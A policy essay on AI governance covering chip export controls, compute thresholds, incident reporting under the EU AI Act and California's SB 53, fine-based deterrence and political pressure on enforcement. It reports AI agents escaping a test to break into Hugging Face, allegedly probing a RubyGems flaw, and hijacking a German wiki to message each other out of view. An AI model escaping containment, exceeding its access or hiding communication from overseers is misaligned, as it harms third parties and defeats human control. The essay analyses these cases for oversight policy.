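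Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after problems with inspecting shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, as is the Justice Department. Representative Brian Mast, who had heard the general counsel testify in private the day before, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video-game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

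Huang promised a new compliance chief, a board committee on export controls and software to track chips. His testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens, because he had strong reasons to deny it, but it doesn't show how many chips are smuggled. If Nvidia can't track its chips past the first few buyers, its own count would be no better than an outsider's.

Remote access is another gap in the controls, alongside smuggling. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers use restricted chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The bureau had described the same practice in 2023 and asked cloud companies for advice on how to regulate it. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls.

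### Did the chip controls slow China?

They probably did, although the best evidence concerns a different restriction. Since 2022 the US and its allies have also limited exports of the machines that make advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei can't make competitive chips because these limits have left its supplier SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, stuck with an older production process. Even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 4 million in 2027, a very generous assumption, it would go from producing about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia to producing 2%, because Nvidia's output would grow faster.

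Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Huawei's chips have many defects and that the supply is split among different developers. Both problems make a very large training run harder, though not impossible.

The equipment limits are harder to evade than the chip threshold. Only a few companies make the most advanced machines, which are enormous and need constant maintenance by the manufacturer. They are much harder to smuggle than a server, and linking many cheap machines can't produce the same result.

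The chip threshold and the equipment limits also depend on each other. If China could make good chips itself, a limit on Nvidia's sales would only cost Nvidia money. Nvidia and AMD already warn that tighter controls will speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry. Chinese chip companies have attracted investors, and shares in Moore Threads rose about 500% when it went public in December 2025. But a high share price doesn't make a company better at producing chips, and the Chinese government would presumably want its own chip industry even if Nvidia could sell there freely.

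The effect on Chinese AI models seems smaller, since the best open models, many of them Chinese, are only about four months behind the frontier. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with efficient training methods, distillation, smuggled chips and legal ones like the H800. They might have caught up completely without the controls, but nobody can observe that, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole four months to export rules. A chip shortage may limit a company more in serving millions of users or running thousands of AI researchers than in training a single model.

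### How far the comparison applies to AI models

A limit on training compute avoids the weakness that ruined the MTOPS rule. It adds up the operations on all the chips in a training run, so a developer gains nothing by using a thousand slow machines instead of a hundred fast ones. But like MTOPS, it depends on a unit that suited one generation of technology. The 2006 formula improved on MTOPS by ignoring calculations on short numbers, but sixteen years later officials needed to count those calculations. A law that counts only training may similarly become outdated as developers rely more on inference.

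Companies are likely to design models to fit under a limit if crossing it would shut them out of a market. Nvidia would have lost most of its Chinese sales without the A800 and the H20. The compute thresholds in force only trigger duties, so a developer has much less reason to stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The temporary ceiling in the Sanders and Casar bill would give developers a stronger reason to stay under the limit.

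When American officials raised the computer thresholds, they showed that faster machines were widely available but hardly examined what people could do with them. The European Commission could easily do the same if it raised its threshold only because many companies now exceed 10²⁵. However, the Commission could test the models between the old threshold and the new one, which would put it in a better position than the officials of 2000, who had to guess what a foreign laboratory would do with a computer.

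A model's weights are more like encryption software than like chips, because people can copy them freely. The chip controls worked as well as they did because someone has to manufacture and ship every chip.

The courts' reasoning about encryption is harder to apply to AI model weights. The courts protected source code largely because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read, so a government could more easily defend a limit on publishing them than a limit on publishing training code or research papers, which communicate ideas. The proposed international ceiling on training would restrict both code and papers, and in the United States it would probably face a challenge like Bernstein's.

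Export limits restrict people outside the country that sets them. American officials could keep encryption weak abroad while Americans used the strong version, at least until the web made the distinction impractical. AI laws mostly regulate developers at home or companies that want to sell there, which makes enforcement easier because officials can demand records from companies within their reach and fine them. But a domestic limit also deprives a country's own voters of whatever it forbids.

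Key length was easily the best of the three units. It measured the work of a brute-force attack exactly, and no design could give a 40-bit key more than 2⁴⁰ possible values. The limit still failed, because businesses needed the same strong encryption that the government wanted to keep from its targets. A better measure of AI capability would therefore not be enough to save a limit on a skill such as programming, which both customers and attackers want.

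## Detection, penalties and political reversal

American export officials have decades of experience enforcing limits on hardware, yet smugglers still seem to have got several hundred thousand AI chips past them. The offices that enforce AI laws are much newer. Most of their rules are trigger thresholds, so a company breaks the law by failing to report, test or keep its own promises, not by building too capable a model. These failures usually happen inside the company, where outsiders rarely see them.

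### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* dates the start of the attack to 9 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, according to Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, and announced that an autonomous AI agent was behind it. Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue suspected a leading AI developer. About a week after the announcement, OpenAI said its models were responsible, DW reported.

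The European Commission relied on company disclosures to learn of the OpenAI incident, but accounts differ on whether it was told privately first. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told them before the incident became public, and that Anthropic had done the same about its models' break-ins at three organisations (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. Both accounts could be roughly right if OpenAI briefed officials before its own announcement but after Hugging Face's.

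OpenAI filed a formal report on the attack, as the AI Act required. Article 55 obliges the provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act defines a serious incident by harm such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious damage to property, so a model's escape might not be reportable if it caused alarm but none of these harms.

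OpenAI had to report the attack to the EU but not to California, its home state. State officials said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is largely because of how the statute is worded. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) quotes one category of reportable incident as "loss of control of a foundation model causing death or bodily injury", and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

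Investigators want to hear about accidents before anyone dies, so that they can learn from them with the least harm. A reporting rule that applies only after an injury misses most of these accidents. The EU's code of practice partly makes up for this. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that signatories must consider "near misses" when they reassess their risks, although the AI Act never mentions them. But signatories don't have to report each near miss to the AI Office.

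In a less reassuring incident in May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed this in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

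In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed receiving a report on this, while Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI hadn't reported it. The public can't check which account is right because the Commission doesn't publish the reports or even their dates.

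Anthropic found its three cases by searching more than 140,000 of its own test runs, apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. Google disclosed a similar incident in September. None of these accounts describes a regulator discovering an incident.

### The AI Office since August

The AI Office has been able to compel providers since 2 August 2026, having previously been limited to talking to them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes escalating powers, starting with demands for documents. If the documents aren't enough, the office can evaluate the model, order the provider to fix problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it recalled. The Commission can also impose fines.

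It used the first of these powers within a month. Mondaq dates the first requests for information to 29 August, but they probably went out earlier that week. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives the date as 24 August. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests in an interview on 26 August (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mondaq's date matches the weekend when she announced them on LinkedIn (Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*).

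More than 30 companies received requests, but this figure overstates the scrutiny of dangerous capabilities. According to Mondaq, it refers to companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, which is mainly a copyright matter. A separate set of requests went to developers of advanced models and covered how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen said that some developers didn't receive this second request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

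The requests also had limited force. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores one receives a second, and risks a fine only if it ignores that too.

In October the Commission turned to the summer's incidents. On 9 October it convened its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss loss of control and AI that improves itself (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). The same day, a news agency report first named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests for information (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

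Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this request an investigation, although the Commission describes such requests as a step before a formal investigation. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction, and it doesn't appear to have announced either since.

The EU has few people to enforce its AI Act. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that the whole office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. If "more than 30" models exceed the EU's compute threshold, as one count suggests, the evaluation unit has about one person per model. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028, each person would have to cover between four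 and five. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the 2027 budget.

National authorities are further behind. According to 高, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The delay mostly affects high-risk systems, which national authorities supervise. The AI Office can act against a frontier developer without them.

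The office needs people to come forward. It has opened a complaints tool for the public, a channel for companies that build products on other firms' models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. The channel for companies may be the most useful for finding routine breaches, since a business customer may notice that a provider's documentation is wrong. Officials are more likely to learn of an incident inside a laboratory from an employee.

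### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Even with a full account of an incident, the Commission might not be able to prove a breach. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems.

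The Commission says the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, says officials can enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. But Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament say the current rules leave Europeans unprotected during testing (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

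The Commission has a fairly good case over Hugging Face because one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI owed duties on that model regardless of the status of the unreleased one that worked alongside it. A case involving only unreleased models would be much harder. The Commission could argue that a test becomes a real-world test once the model reaches real systems, but the company would reply that it never intended to run a real-world test.

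If a court sided with the company, the EU could recall a model after its release but might be unable to punish the developer for letting it escape beforehand. The code of practice offers a partial workaround, which Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests to Soares. By signing it, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to reassess their risks after serious incidents, so officials could ask whether they did.

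### California's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and little information about its first year is public. Safety frameworks are public, but incident reports and summaries of internal risk go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office will start publishing anonymised incident summaries in 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Until then, nobody outside the government can count the reports or tell whether companies have filed the ones the law requires.

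CalMatters (2025) reported that, just before the law took effect, only three of 13 AI companies studied by a Stanford group regularly produced incident reports. The attorney general doesn't appear to have penalised anyone under the law so far. That could mean that companies are complying, or that officials can't tell when they aren't.

The Carnegie Endowment's study supports the law's basic approach of letting companies design their own safeguards while officials check their claims. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. But the Carnegie study treats some basic questions as open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also says California needs to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

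Oversight has so far relied more on trust than on verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If a company's framework promises 50 tests before each release but the company runs only 30, the published framework will not show the shortfall.

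An employee could reveal the missing tests, but late amendments narrowed the law's protection for whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The statute protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found the problem by chance might not qualify. This is a poor way to save money, since whistleblowers cost the state almost nothing and know things that no inspector could find out quickly.

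California also has to compete with the companies for expertise. One of the Carnegie study's writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the study has joined OpenAI.

California has begun to fill some of these gaps. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent audits of AI models and a registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In November, the state recommended legislation with safety standards, continuing oversight and ways to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Newsom leaves office in January, so the next governor will decide what becomes of the recommendations.

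New York and Illinois have no enforcement record yet, because their laws don't take effect until January. New York's charge on large developers should make its regulator less dependent on the state budget. Illinois will have a better source of evidence than New York once its compulsory audits start in 2028. Until then, its officials will rely on companies' own reports, as California's do.

### When a fine deters

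A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that it will have to pay a fine, F is the size of the fine and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. The gain might be the cost of the tests it skipped, or the extra sales from releasing a model two weeks early.

SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The EU allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The figures in the table are for a single violation and do not account for the exchange rate.

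| Annual revenue | California's maximum | Share of revenue | EU maximum | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1 million | 0.2% | 15 million | 3% |
| 5 billion | 1 million | 0.02% | 150 million | 3% |
| 20 billion | 1 million | 0.005% | 600 million | 3% |

A firm with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine per violation, about every 26 minutes. If the firm gains $10 million by skipping an assessment, one such fine won't deter it, even if the state is certain to catch it. The attorney general could try to count each false statement as a separate violation, but would need at least ten to match the gain. The law lets only the attorney general, not members of the public, sue over these breaches.

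The EU's maximum fine of €600 million looks much more effective. With a gain of €10 million, it would deter the same firm if p were above about 1.7%. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. A more realistic fine might be a tenth of the maximum, or €60 million, which would deter the firm only if p were above about 17%.

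To collect a fine, officials have to notice the breach, prove it and be willing to punish it. If they succeed half the time at each stage, then

p = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

and the expected fine is €7.5 million, less than the gain. If whistleblowers and audits raised the chance of noticing from 50% to 80%, the expected fine would rise to €12 million and the breach would no longer pay. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show why it can be cheaper to improve detection than to fight for higher fines. California would need to do both, because its cap is so low that detection alone can't make up for it.

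Losing a market can cost more than a fine. Suppose a company with €20 billion in revenue earns a fifth of it in the EU, or about €11 million a day. If the Commission took its models off the market, the lost revenue would match the maximum fine in 55 days. The company would probably also lose customers for good, since they would have to switch to a competitor.

Officials would hesitate to carry out this threat because European businesses that depend on the model would suffer too. Pandit also warns that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. And the Commission can't take a model off the market if the company has never sold it, which was true of some of the models that escaped.

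Other pressures don't depend on AI regulators. Investors can sue a company that misleads them about its safety, and Anthropic, which plans to sell shares to the public, may well fear lawsuits from future shareholders more than a $1 million fine. Victims of an attack could also sue for damages, though the EU has made this harder by shelving planned AI liability rules. The EU's directive on defective products lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will, and a court would have to decide whether that excuse works for an escaped model.

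Bad publicity is probably the strongest deterrent for many developers, but it can also discourage them from reporting incidents. A company that reports an incident immediately gets bad headlines that it might have avoided by staying silent. To reduce this disincentive, the EU's code states that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That helps with regulators but not with journalists or customers, so there also has to be a penalty for failing to report.

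### Revoked orders and threatened state laws

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked the executive order containing the first American reporting rule based on training compute. President Biden had signed the order less than fifteen months earlier, and the rule ended before anyone could judge its enforcement. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, without showing that the threshold was wrong or that the reports were useless.

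The threshold of 10²⁶ operations survived in the state laws. A statute is harder to remove than an executive order, because a legislature has to vote to repeal it. The companies also had less reason to object to a state version, since they had already had to prepare for the federal rule.

The administration then turned against the state laws. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order to discourage states from regulating AI. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it absurd for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

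An executive order can't cancel a state statute. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress that overrides, or preempts, state law. The order doesn't seem to have deterred the states much. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after it, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. Still, a company that expects preemption has a reason to delay spending on compliance, and a state has a reason not to hire inspectors it may soon have to dismiss.

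Congress remains the larger threat to these laws. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would override some of them. Whether that would weaken oversight depends on what replaced them. Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard, while ARI considers it unfit because nobody verifies compliance. A federal law with compulsory audits could be stricter than any state law now in force, but one that copied SB 53 and barred states from going further would stop the Illinois audits before they began.

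A government can also undo a limit without repealing it. An attorney general can decline to bring cases, and a legislature can leave inspectors' posts unfunded. Neither requires a public vote on the law itself, so voters are less likely to notice.

### American pressure on Brussels

The AI Act is safer from repeal, because both the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree. Its enforcement is more vulnerable to outside pressure. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reported in July.

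An EU official who asked for anonymity admitted to AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology (The New Indian Express). In the deterrence example, this hesitation reduces the willingness to punish. With detection at 80% and proof at 50%, cutting that willingness from 50% to 10% would lower the expected fine from €12 million to €2.4 million, even though the statutory maximum would still be €600 million.

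One anonymous remark doesn't prove that the AI Office has held back, and the fine on Google is evidence against it, since the Commission went ahead despite years of American complaints about its digital rules. The Commission might be equally firm with an AI company, although Europe would find it harder to replace the few frontier models than one search engine, especially if Washington retaliated by restricting access to all of them.

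The June export order showed that such restrictions can affect regulators as well as customers. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American controls, and the same official conceded that this could happen again. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to evaluate a model, but a developer can hardly obey a European demand for access if its own government forbids that access. Benifei wants Europe to build its own chips, cloud services and publicly funded AI research, which would reduce its dependence on the United States but take many years.

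### The case for restraint

A new regulator has good reasons not to begin with a large fine. Its staff are still learning how the companies work, and terms such as "serious incident" have no settled meaning. If the Commission fined OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and then lost in court on the testing exemption, every developer would know that the Commission could not act against escapes during testing. The Commission might do better to wait for a clearer case, or to ask legislators to fix the wording first.

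Cooperation also produces information that compulsion might not. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before it could fine them. The AI Office plans to keep relying on "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers where these fall short, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*. A company that expected a heavy fine for every honest report would have its lawyers edit each one, or argue that the incident wasn't serious enough to report. Reason Foundation makes a related argument for SB 53, that a state should learn from disclosures and incident reports before writing rigid rules against hypothetical harms.

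Others think restraint could easily become a habit. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers firmly, expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape later enforcement for years. That period began in August and will end by early February. Touzet also wants the office to concentrate its small staff on the few companies with the most capable models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute calls the information requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

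Patience is most justified when a company reports promptly, answers questions fully and fixes the fault. It is much less justified when outsiders have to reveal an incident, or when the company's voluntary answers are inadequate, as the AI Office judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's to be. Officials could therefore treat a company much more leniently for problems it reports than for those it conceals. The Commission could begin doing this without winning the argument over testing, because it can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer to a formal request. It could reasonably start by asking about RubyGems, since OpenAI and the researchers disagree about what OpenAI's agents did there.
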